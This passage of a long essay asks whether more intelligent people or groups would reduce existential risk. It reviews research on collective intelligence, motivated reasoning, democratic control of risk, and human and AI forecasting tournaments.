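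The division into malice and error leaves out many of the people who matter most. The two states in the arms race, for example, knew the exact risk and accepted it. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* describes another group, people who know their behaviour contributes to problems such as antibiotic resistance but do not care enough to change it. Both groups would learn little from better reasoning.

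These doubts also apply to hopes for a new generation of exceptional minds. The Slate essay describes a proposal called iterated embryo selection, in which scientists would choose the most promising embryo, grow eggs and sperm from its stem cells, combine them into new embryos and repeat. It cites an estimate by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of ten rounds could raise IQ by up to 130 points. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026) reports that an advocate named Benson-Tilsen hopes some children selected for intelligence will end the threat from advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares place similar hopes in enhanced researchers. But someone able to make advanced AI safe could probably also help build a dangerous system, and competing companies would have strong reason to hire that person.

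### Reaching the danger sooner

Faster progress can make people safer by shortening their exposure to other dangers, but it can also bring them to a new danger before they have prepared for it.

Suppose that humanity faces a background risk of 0.1% a year from hazards such as nuclear war, until it goes through a dangerous transition to some powerful new technology. Suppose also that a successful transition ends the background risk, perhaps because the technology provides good defences. If the transition is 100 years away, the background risk adds up to about 9.5%. If enhancement speeds up science so much that the transition comes in 50 years, it adds up to only 4.9%. But the hurry might leave less time for safety research and for negotiating treaties, so let the risk of the transition itself rise from 10% to 15%. The chances of surviving both dangers are

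slow path: 0.999^100 × 0.90 ≈ 81.4%

fast path: 0.999^50 × 0.85 ≈ 80.9%

Doubling the speed of progress therefore makes almost no difference to survival in this example. The fast path would be better if hurrying raised the transition risk to less than about 14.4%. Which path is better also depends on how dangerous it is to wait.

| Background risk per year | Survival on the slow path | Survival on the fast path |
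|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 81% |
| 0.2% | 74% | 77% |

Bostrom's 1% drug would have a much smaller effect. If the transition were 100 years away, the drug would bring it forward by about one year. An increase in the transition's risk from 10% to 10.1% would be enough to cancel the benefit.

A supporter of enhancement can fairly object that the example treats intelligence only as speed, when more intelligent people might also handle the transition better. If haste raised the transition's risk to 15% but better judgement lowered it to 12%, the chance of survival on the fast path would be about 84%, higher than on the slow path. So it matters what people use their extra ability for, and in particular whether safety research speeds up as much as everything else, which competition may prevent.

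The "reversal test", which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006, creates a further difficulty for the pessimists. Anyone who thinks that raising a quantity would be bad should ask whether lowering it would be good and, if not, explain why the present level is about right. Almost nobody would lower intelligence by putting lead in the water supply, even to reduce the risk from new inventions. A pessimist could reply that both changes are dangerous. A less intelligent population might invent fewer new weapons but would spend longer exposed to existing ones, and to asteroids and epidemics, while a more intelligent one might invent weapons faster than governments could agree on how to control them. This reply would still require evidence that control does lag behind invention.

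### Skill at defending a conclusion

Able people may also use their ability to protect beliefs they already hold. Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, and his colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They showed American adults a small table of results and asked what it meant. Some saw results on whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. They also switched the labels, so that the same numbers supported the ban for some people and counted against it for others.

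They chose numbers that would mislead anyone who read them quickly. In an invented example, 150 of the 200 patients who used a cream got better, and so did 42 of the 50 who did not. A hasty reader notices that 150 is much more than 42. But only 75% of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who did not, so the cream seems to have done harm.

People who had scored well on a numeracy test gave better answers about the skin cream. When the table was about guns, they did much better if the correct answer suited their politics. The most numerate liberals and conservatives also disagreed with each other the most. Kahan and his colleagues thought these people were using their skill selectively, accepting a first impression they liked and doing the arithmetic only when they disliked it.

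Attempts to replicate the result have produced mixed findings. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) did not find that numerate people were more polarised. Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters replied that this study was too small to detect the effect and reported their own successful replication. But when Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a replication whose design they had registered in advance, they did not find clear evidence that bias grew with numeracy. It is uncertain, then, whether skill with numbers makes political bias worse. The more cautious conclusion is that skill does not remove such bias, and this is enough to cast doubt on the idea that a committee will be impartial because its members are clever. However, the participants in these studies worked alone, with nobody to point out their errors.

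### Who decides which risks are acceptable

A group may also make no factual errors and still make decisions that most people would reject. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make this criticism of the field that studies existential risk. They say its most influential approach combines three unusual beliefs: that technology should transform humans into something better, that the best future is the one with the most total well-being, and that concern for the far future should often outweigh concern for people alive now. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Those who want to maximise total well-being are a smaller group still.

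These beliefs affect what the field counts as a disaster. Cremer and Kemp point out that if people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Many people might consider such a future a success. A more intelligent group could not settle this by calculating more carefully, because the disagreement is about what is worth having.

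Estimating how likely a disaster is and deciding whether to risk it are separate tasks. Suppose a project has a 99% chance of succeeding, in which case its owners gain 10 and everybody else gains 40. It has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, in which case the owners lose 50 and everybody else loses 9,950. The owners can expect to gain 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, so they go ahead, but humanity can expect to lose about 50. The owners have estimated the risk perfectly, and greater ability would only help them finish sooner. For an ordinary hazard, a court could correct this by making the owners pay for the harm they cause. Nobody can sue after an extinction, so people outside the group need the power to refuse the risk beforehand.

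Cremer and Kemp also worry about the remedies that a small group might recommend. Bostrom's surveillance system, for example, may appeal to some people and appal others. They warn that rulers often use emergencies to gain power they later keep. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths under governments with more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. They also think the threat of nuclear war made the United States less democratic without necessarily making it safer, since it gave the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

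They want researchers with more varied backgrounds and values, and they want ordinary citizens to deliberate on recommendations before governments adopt them. They expect this to make judgements more accurate as well as fairer, because they believe diverse groups solve problems better. They also think voters are unlikely to accept policies that could kill a large part of the electorate. As evidence that the public can be careful, they cite surveys showing little support for using nuclear weapons, and citizens' assemblies that recommended extensive action on climate change.

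One objection to wider participation is that it may be slower and less expert. A citizens' assembly can take months, while an officer watching a radar screen has only minutes to decide. Members of the public may not be able to tell whether an altered virus could spread between people, and explaining to a large audience how it was altered could be dangerous. The public may also be too cautious, which Cremer and Kemp acknowledge many people say about attitudes to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Refusing a useful technology can also cause deaths.

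This reply is strongest against proposals that the public make technical estimates or handle emergencies. It is much weaker against proposals that citizens decide in advance how much risk a laboratory may impose on them, while experts estimate the risk of each experiment. Legislatures already make similar decisions about the safety of aircraft and power stations, and they have time to take advice.

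Democratic control would do less to limit rivalry between states. Voters can remove a government that endangers them, but foreigners and future generations cannot. Citizens who fear another country may also want their own government to race to develop the technology first.

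## Whether groups have a general intelligence, and what produces it

Torres's case for smarter groups depends on the claim that a group, like a person, has a general level of intelligence that a few tests can measure. If so, a government could in principle test a crisis committee before it had to make any decisions. Otherwise, a group that is excellent at one kind of problem may be poor at another, so anyone who calls it capable has to specify the task.

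### How to extract a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental task tended to do well on most others. For example, schoolchildren with good marks in one subject usually had good marks in the rest. He inferred that a general ability, known as g, affected all the results.

To look for such an ability, researchers first rescale the test scores so that each test contributes the same amount of variation. They then find the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most total variation, which is the first factor. The next factor captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

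The more strongly the tests correlate, the more variation the first factor captures. If there are k tests and every pair of them correlates at r, its share is

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

With five tests and correlations of 0.28, the first factor's share of the variation is 2.12/5, or about 42%. Five unrelated tests would still give 20%, which makes the 42% less impressive. Each test supplies a fifth of the variation, and the first factor always accounts for at least as much as a single test. In a small sample, chance correlations would push the 20% somewhat higher.

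A factor describes correlations without explaining them. Children might do well in every subject because they are bright, sleep well or have parents who pay for tutors. A group might do well at every task because its members cooperate well, are individually clever or try harder than members of other groups. Much of the dispute about group intelligence is over which of these explanations is right.

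### The 2010 experiment

Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, applied Spearman's method to groups. They recruited 699 people and randomly assigned them to groups. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, reasoned about a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and typed a text.

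The correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.12 to 0.50 and averaged 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variation and the second for only 18%, a pattern typical of individual intelligence tests. Woolley and her colleagues used the first factor to calculate each group's c score. This score reflected some tasks much more than others, correlating at 0.86 with performance on the visual puzzles but at only 0.38 with performance on brainstorming.

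The groups then played checkers against a computer. Their c scores correlated with how well they played (0.52), while the correlations for the members' average IQ (0.18) and the highest IQ in the group (0.13) were not statistically significant. But the typing score alone correlated with the checkers result at 0.44, so combining five tasks improved the prediction only modestly.

The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, and its first factor accounted for 44% of the variation. This time the final task was to design buildings. The c score again predicted the results, though less strongly (0.28), and average IQ again did not. But when 63 people did the same task alone, their IQs predicted their results (0.33). Working in a group seemed to weaken the effect of individual intelligence.

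Across both studies, c correlated at 0.15 with the members' average IQ and at 0.19 with the highest IQ in the group. Squaring these figures shows that c shared only about 2% of its variation with average IQ and 4% with the highest. The group's cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c either, but three other things did:

- Groups had higher c scores if their members were better at judging people's mental states from photographs of their eyes (0.26).
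- They had lower scores if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41), according to electronic badges that some of the groups wore.
- They had higher scores if they included a larger share of women (0.23).

The women in the sample scored higher than the men on the eyes test, and this largely accounted for the advantage of groups with more women. When the researchers considered all three influences together, only social perceptiveness remained statistically significant. On this evidence, a group of perceptive men should do about as well as a group of equally perceptive women.

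The finding about conversation is harder to interpret because, although the number of women in each group was random, nobody assigned groups to take turns equally. Equal turns may help a group think, or members may speak equally because several of them have something useful to say. In the second case, making everyone talk for the same length of time might not help.

### Other teams look for the factor

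Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, tested 86 groups whose members communicated only by text, and did not find a dominant general factor. The groups thought of ways to attract tourists to a town, chose which applicants a college should admit, planned a shopping trip and ran an imaginary sweet factory. Their factory profits barely correlated with their scores on the other three tasks (0.02, 0.01 and 0.15). Online communication is probably not the whole explanation, because in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014), Woolley's team found a c factor in 36 groups that used text chat.

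In LSE's *Do groups of smart people perform better*, a summary for a general audience, Barlow and Dennis warned that choosing "the best and the brightest" is a poor strategy for most group work. They thought the nature of the task and the way members communicate matter more.

Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 106 groups in Britain and India and found a general factor, but the average IQ of a group's members accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.9 between average IQ and the general factor, compared with 0.15 in the 2010 research. They found no significant link with turn-taking, social perceptiveness or the share of women.

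The choice of tasks may explain much of this disagreement. Bates and Gupta used problems like those in individual intelligence tests, such as visual puzzles and words with missing letters. One clever member can often solve such a problem and show the others the answer, whereas typing a text together depends more on dividing up the work. Woolley's data fit this explanation, since the highest IQ in a group correlated at 0.33 with the group's score on the visual puzzles but at −0.04 with its score on the shopping plan.

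### Is it a real factor?

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from six samples and argued that a general factor, known as c, does not explain much about how groups perform across a wide range of tasks. They objected that some tasks had little connection with c. For example, in Woolley's second study, the correlation between c and moral reasoning was only 0.11, according to figures that Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) compiled for a review of this research in *g versus c*. The two shared about 1% of their variation, so a group's c would barely help predict how well it reasoned about a moral problem.

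Credé and Howardson also suspected that the effort and abilities of members had inflated the correlations. A bored group, for instance, will probably do badly at every task. If some groups are bored and others are not, their scores on different tasks will correlate even if groups have no general ability.

Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted the correlations and that the data did not support their explanation. The 2010 finding that motivation did not predict c is also some evidence against boredom as the cause. But Woolley and her co-authors agreed that researchers needed better measures of collective intelligence.

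Credé thinks groups are too complex for one factor to predict how well they do, according to the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017). He thinks leadership, communication and decision-making skills all matter, and that managers like the idea of a single factor because they want a "silver bullet". His view may be closer to Woolley's than it appears. If good communication helps with almost every task, scores on those tasks will correlate, and a statistician will find a general factor. The remaining question would be whether to call that factor intelligence.

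*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) offers the strongest evidence for c so far. It pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. Two of the researchers, Woolley and Thomas Malone, had also worked on the 2010 experiment. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and c accounted for 44% of the variation, much as it had in 2010. Carnegie Mellon University, where Woolley works, reported that how a group collaborated was about twice as important for predicting c as its members' individual skill. Social perceptiveness and the share of women remained significant predictors.

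Janssens, Meslec and Leenders (2022) explain in *Collective intelligence in teams* that the measure of collaboration covered how well members coordinated their work and whether their contributions matched their skills. A group that scores high on such a measure is already doing much of what success requires, so it is not very surprising that the measure predicts success.

Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) raise a more basic objection to the pooled result in *High-performing teams*. Riedl and colleagues included only studies that used the original team's online tests, and about half of these studies were unpublished. They left out published studies that used other tests, and most of those studies had reached different conclusions. The pooled result therefore shows that one set of tasks gives consistent results with many kinds of people, but not that a different set would reveal the same factor.

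The 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues covered 19 samples, 12 of them from Woolley and her collaborators. All 12 reproduced the c factor, while all seven samples from independent researchers partly or completely failed to. This does not prove that anyone did anything wrong, since the independent researchers mostly chose their own tasks and no study in the review repeated the original experiment exactly. But a general ability should appear whichever reasonable tasks a researcher chooses.

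Rowe and colleagues describe another review that found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles and numerical problems. Tasks that involved planning, creativity or conflict between members needed several factors. If this is right, the c factor is least useful for the kind of decision that existential risks involve. A cabinet deciding whether to sign a treaty, for example, has no known correct answer to check its decision against.

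### How much c predicts

A general factor is useful only if it predicts how well groups will do on new tasks. The 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues therefore combined studies in which groups took a set of tests and then attempted a separate task. It also gives results from older research on teams for comparison.

| Predictor | Correlation with group performance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.26 | 857 groups, nearly all from the original team |
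| Members' average IQ, in studies of c | 0.06 | 366 groups |
| Members' average IQ, in older research | 0.28 | three earlier meta-analyses |
| Quality of teamwork | 0.27 | a meta-analysis of 138 studies |

The older research suggests that c and IQ are about equally good at predicting what a group can do, although the top two rows alone make c look far better. Rowe and colleagues think the comparison in those rows was unfair to IQ. The studies measured c with group tasks and IQ with different, individual ones, and in at least one study many people may have scored too close to the top of the IQ test for it to distinguish between them. About 80% of the samples were also too small to detect effects of this size reliably. Rowe and colleagues advise employers and schools to keep using IQ tests and to remain sceptical about c.

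The correlation also varied widely between studies, from −0.15 for how much video-game teams learned over six months to 0.58 for how fast groups learned to coordinate in an economic game. The margin of error for the average of 0.26 runs from 0.10 to 0.40.

A correlation of 0.26 means that c shares about 7% of its variation with performance. It also allows a forecast. A group's expected performance, in standard deviations from the average, is its c score in standard deviations multiplied by the correlation. For a group 2.5 standard deviations above average in c, that is

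2.5 × 0.26 = 0.65

About one group in 160 has a c score this high. Such a group is expected to perform 0.65 standard deviations above average, better than about 74% of groups. If performance follows a bell curve, about a quarter of these high-scoring groups would do worse than the average group. A government that tested hundreds of groups and chose the best as its crisis committee would therefore improve its chances, but the committee could easily perform poorly.

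### Newer and smaller studies

In their 2024 experiment, Rowe and colleagues tested 85 students at an Australian university in 29 groups. The groups took two vocabulary tests, solved visual puzzles, answered questions about a short film and listed the consequences of everyone having an extra thumb. Two factors described the results better than one. One factor covered the vocabulary tests and the other covered the remaining three tasks, which resembles an old distinction between what people know and how well they reason about something new. The two factors correlated only weakly (0.25).

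This is not strong evidence for exactly two factors. Another method the researchers tried suggested three, and the two-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. With only 29 groups, a few unusual ones could have changed the result.

The study also found no significant link between group performance and social perceptiveness, turn-taking or the share of women, but with only 29 groups it could have missed one. The correlation between social perceptiveness and the groups' total score was 0.27, almost the same as the 0.26 that Woolley's team reported with c, and is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.11 to 0.58. The other two results were less favourable to the original claims. Groups with more women did slightly worse (−0.17), and groups in which some members talked much more than others did slightly better (0.19), though chance could explain both.

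On one task, solving visual puzzles, members' average IQ correlated strongly with the group's performance (0.69), which supports Bates and Gupta's view that clever people make clever groups when the group task resembles an IQ test. Neither c nor IQ significantly predicted how well groups did on a final exercise, in which they imagined being stranded on the Moon and ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival.

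Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, tested 105 pairs of Australian students on problems with a single correct answer. Their recipe for a successful pair was "equal parts cognitive ability and confidence plus a pinch of social sensitivity". They found a common factor in three of the tasks, but only after removing a geography quiz that was barely related to it. The quiz was unreliable, which gave them a reason to drop it, but leaving out a task that doesn't fit still makes the factor less general.

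One of their tests used questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students working alone got 48% of these questions right and were on average 74% confident in their answers. After discussing the same questions with a partner, they got 70% right and were 84% confident. Discussion cut their overconfidence from about 26 percentage points to 13. Part of the improvement may have come from having a second try, but pairs also did better than individuals on visual puzzles they had not already seen.

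Blanchard and colleagues also question the eyes test that Woolley's team used. They cite research showing that many people score close to the maximum, which makes it hard to tell them apart, and that the test partly measures vocabulary. Groups whose members have large vocabularies might therefore appear more perceptive than they are, and some of the link between social perceptiveness and c could be a link between verbal intelligence and c.

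So far, the evidence for the finding about women comes mainly from the original team's tests, and the independent studies by Bates and Gupta and by Rowe and colleagues did not reproduce it. Fairness and a wider choice of talented people are good reasons to include women in groups that make important decisions, whether or not the finding holds.

### Gains that need no teamwork

Groups can outperform individuals without any special talent for cooperation. In an experiment described in the 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues, people took an IQ test alone, without speaking to each other. The researchers then formed imaginary groups at random and took the most common answer to each question as the group's answer. The individuals had an average IQ of 122, and groups of 12 scored the equivalent of 145.

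Voting worked because people who did not know the answer made different mistakes, while those who knew it agreed. It would not help if most people made the same mistake.

Talking can even make a group perform worse. Janssens and colleagues cite a Yale experiment in which groups that brainstormed together produced significantly fewer ideas than the same number of people thinking alone. So when a group does well, researchers have to check whether it did better than its members could have by voting or combining their separate work.

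### Diversity and ability

Cremer and Kemp, who want a wider range of people to study existential risk, expect diverse groups to solve problems better. The best-known argument for this is a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page proved in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). People often summarise it as "diversity trumps ability".

A small invented example shows how the theorem works. A city is choosing between four plans, which are worth 60, 70, 80 and 100. Three advisers can each make certain improvements:

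- Ann can turn the 60 plan into the 70 plan and the 70 plan into the 80 plan, but she cannot improve the 80 plan.
- Ben can only turn the 80 plan into the 100 plan.
- Cat can only turn the 60 plan into the 70 plan.

If each adviser is equally likely to start from any of the four plans, Ann reaches an average of 85, Ben 82.5 and Cat 80. Ann is the best adviser, but a team of ten people exactly like her would average only 85, because they would all get stuck at the same plan. Ann and Ben together always reach 100.

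The theorem depends on several conditions. Every adviser must be able to make some improvements, but none can reach the best plan every time. Whenever a plan falls short of the best, somebody in the population must be able to improve it. One type of adviser must be better than all the others. The teams must be fairly large, and they must come from a very large population with many copies of each type. In such a population, the most able people are all copies of Ann, while a large random team will almost certainly include an Ann, a Ben and a Cat.

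In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is trivial once one understands these conditions. The theorem compares a team that contains every kind of adviser, including the best one, with a team that contains only copies of a single adviser, and its assumptions guarantee that the first team does better. Real experts are not copies of one another, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a diverse group of people to beat a group of experts.

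Thompson's criticism is a convincing objection to the slogan, but the example still contains a useful warning. If experts with the same training all get stuck in the same place, adding another of them does not help, but adding someone with a different relevant skill may. The example does not show that every difference helps, since Ben and Cat together reach only 85, no better than Ann alone.

The advisers also always recognise a better plan when they see one, and they agree on what makes a plan better. People dealing with existential risks often lack these advantages. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that researchers can tell a real solution to the alignment problem from one that only seems right. If researchers can't, a more varied team might produce more proposals without getting better at recognising the one that works. Rival governments may also disagree about which outcome they want.

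### From checkers to catastrophe

These numbers still give some support to the view that only exceptional groups are good enough, because a small improvement in average performance can greatly reduce the number of very bad results. Suppose performance follows a bell curve and a group causes a disaster whenever its performance falls within the worst 1% for all groups. If the correlation of 0.26 holds, a group 2.5 standard deviations above average in c would cause a disaster in only about 0.1% of its decisions. By the fatal-error formula, this would raise the chance of surviving 100 decisions from 37% to 90%.

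The rate of disaster falls only to about 0.5% if the correlation is 0.10, the bottom of the margin of error, but to about 0.01% if it is 0.40. The calculation also assumes that whatever makes a group slightly better on average protects it from its rarest and worst mistakes. The experiments measured how well groups usually did, and included far too few attempts to count failures that happen once in a hundred or a thousand times. A group that usually does very well might still share a false belief that leads to disaster.

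The groups in these experiments also had a common goal, and their members had little reason to deceive one another. They played checkers, designed buildings and gave student presentations, and could do little harm if they failed. None of the studies tried to find out how high a c a group would need to manage a nuclear crisis or a dangerous virus, or whether a group with an average score and good safeguards would do as well.

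## Whether capable groups decide better when the stakes are high

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to a government's cabinet and then provoke a crisis to test how well they decide. The closest substitutes are histories of crises that governments have faced and contests in which people forecast real political events.

### A tournament for forecasters

In 2011, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, launched a forecasting tournament. Five university-based groups competed to predict, for example, whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date, or whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office in Italy before 2012. A group that included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock won two years in a row, while also running experiments on its own volunteers.

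The tournament used a Brier score that adds the squared errors for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question, this gives twice the figure of the simpler version. Suppose a forecaster says that an event has a 90% chance of happening, and so a 10% chance of not happening. The score is then

if it happens: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

if it does not: (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Somebody who always said 50% would score 0.50 on every yes-or-no question.

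*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments. Volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree and received a flat payment regardless of accuracy. The researchers randomly decided who would be trained and who would work in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. Team members shared news articles and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers (roughly the top 2%), whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams.

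The average scores in the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month, were as follows.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

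In the middle two weeks, training improved the scores of people working alone by 0.03, teamwork without training improved them by 0.07, and the two together by 0.11. The superforecasters did better by another 0.09. In the first year, some people worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. They did better than those who saw no forecasts and worse than those in teams, which suggests that discussion helped in a way that seeing other people's numbers did not.

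The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain. Part of it must be skill, because people who had only been lucky would have fallen back towards the average in the next round. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters did not in either of two years. But the researchers put the top performers in elite teams and left no comparable group in ordinary teams, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from picking good people and how much from putting them together. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

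### How much intelligence helped

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, looked for what distinguished the better forecasters among 743 people who had taken part in both years, excluding the elite teams. They measured fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, with a standard test of visual patterns.

| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
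|---|---|
| How often people updated their forecasts | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Training | 0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

Fluid intelligence accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions of the tournament to 0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice helped participants with lower fluid intelligence catch up.

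These figures probably understate the effect of intelligence across the whole population, because the volunteers were unusually bright, which left less room for differences in intelligence to show. They did about as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. Intelligence may also have helped partly through effort, since people with higher intelligence scores updated their forecasts more often.

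Updating's place at the top of the table may be misleading. Anyone who returns to a question close to its deadline has more information than someone who answered only once, earlier, and will score better even if their judgment is no better. When Mellers and her colleagues looked only at people's first forecasts, frequent updaters no longer had an advantage, but accuracy was still strongly linked with intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork.

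Personal characteristics together predicted forecasting accuracy (0.31) about as well as training and teamwork did (0.34). A government that wanted more accurate forecasts would therefore have about as much reason to train forecasters and let them argue as to recruit intelligent people.

Good forecasting habits can fail, as they did on a question about whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. Such incidents were fairly rare, so the best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Those scores are equivalent to forecasting 15% and 19% throughout. The trained teams did badly because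 they started from how often such incidents had happened, which works well on most questions.

### When the question is extinction

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and half were experts, many of them in artificial intelligence, biological threats, nuclear war or climate change. For several months they made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for good explanations.

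The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about artificial intelligence. AI experts gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%.

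Few participants changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less puzzling if they were looking for evidence to support what they already thought, which they may do more freely when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

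The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to work out which near-term events would change their minds. The worried group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the 0.12% given by the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. If a government asked both groups whether to pay for a costly precaution, it could easily get opposite advice, even though both were worth consulting.

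Critics have pointed to weaknesses in the main tournament. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Question wording may also greatly affect estimates of small probabilities. In an accompanying survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when respondents gave a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds. An employee of the Institute expected the effect to be weaker among experts and superforecasters, which seems likely, but nobody had measured it in those groups.

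*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the first 38 shorter-term questions to be resolved, found that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were too hopeful about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

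Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, which is a reason not to conclude that the experts were right about AI all along. Individuals in neither group did better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the extension of current trends. The review also found no link between how accurate people were on these questions and how likely they thought human extinction was. A government therefore could not use short-term accuracy to decide whose estimate of extinction to trust.

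### Machines that forecast

A group that lacks accurate forecasts may soon be able to buy them. AI forecasters read the news and estimate probabilities as people do, but much faster. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

The gap has since narrowed quickly or closed. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continually updated test, also uses Brier scores. In an earlier set of results, published in the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best AI model scored 0.101 and superforecasters did better, with 0.081. In July 2026, the institute judged the newest results more consistent with equality than with either side being ahead, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On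 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the claim that machines match superforecasters. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters' scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the machines have kept improving and answering new questions. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it adds that the test has only yes-or-no questions and that an entrant could copy the current price on a betting market. The first objection is serious, and the Institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

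More independent observers are cautious too. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, questions claims that AI matches human forecasters when the AI was tested on past events, because the answers may have been in its training data. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published in Telling the Future by a writer who works with an AI forecasting company, says AI is now close to human performance but describes the cup results as more like exhibition matches than strict contests.

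Most questions in these tests are also about what will happen, whereas a leader has to know what will happen *if* the government does one thing rather than another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Experts its writer consulted thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on them. During a nuclear crisis, an accurate estimate of the chance of war would help a leader less than knowing whether a blockade or an air strike was more likely to lead to war.

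### Why accuracy over months may not be enough

People learned to forecast in these tournaments under favourable conditions. They answered an average of 121 questions over two years and soon found out how they had done. Many of the questions had precedents to start from. In earlier research, Tetlock asked professionals in 1988 to predict political events up to five years ahead, and they often struggled to beat simple formulas or even chance.

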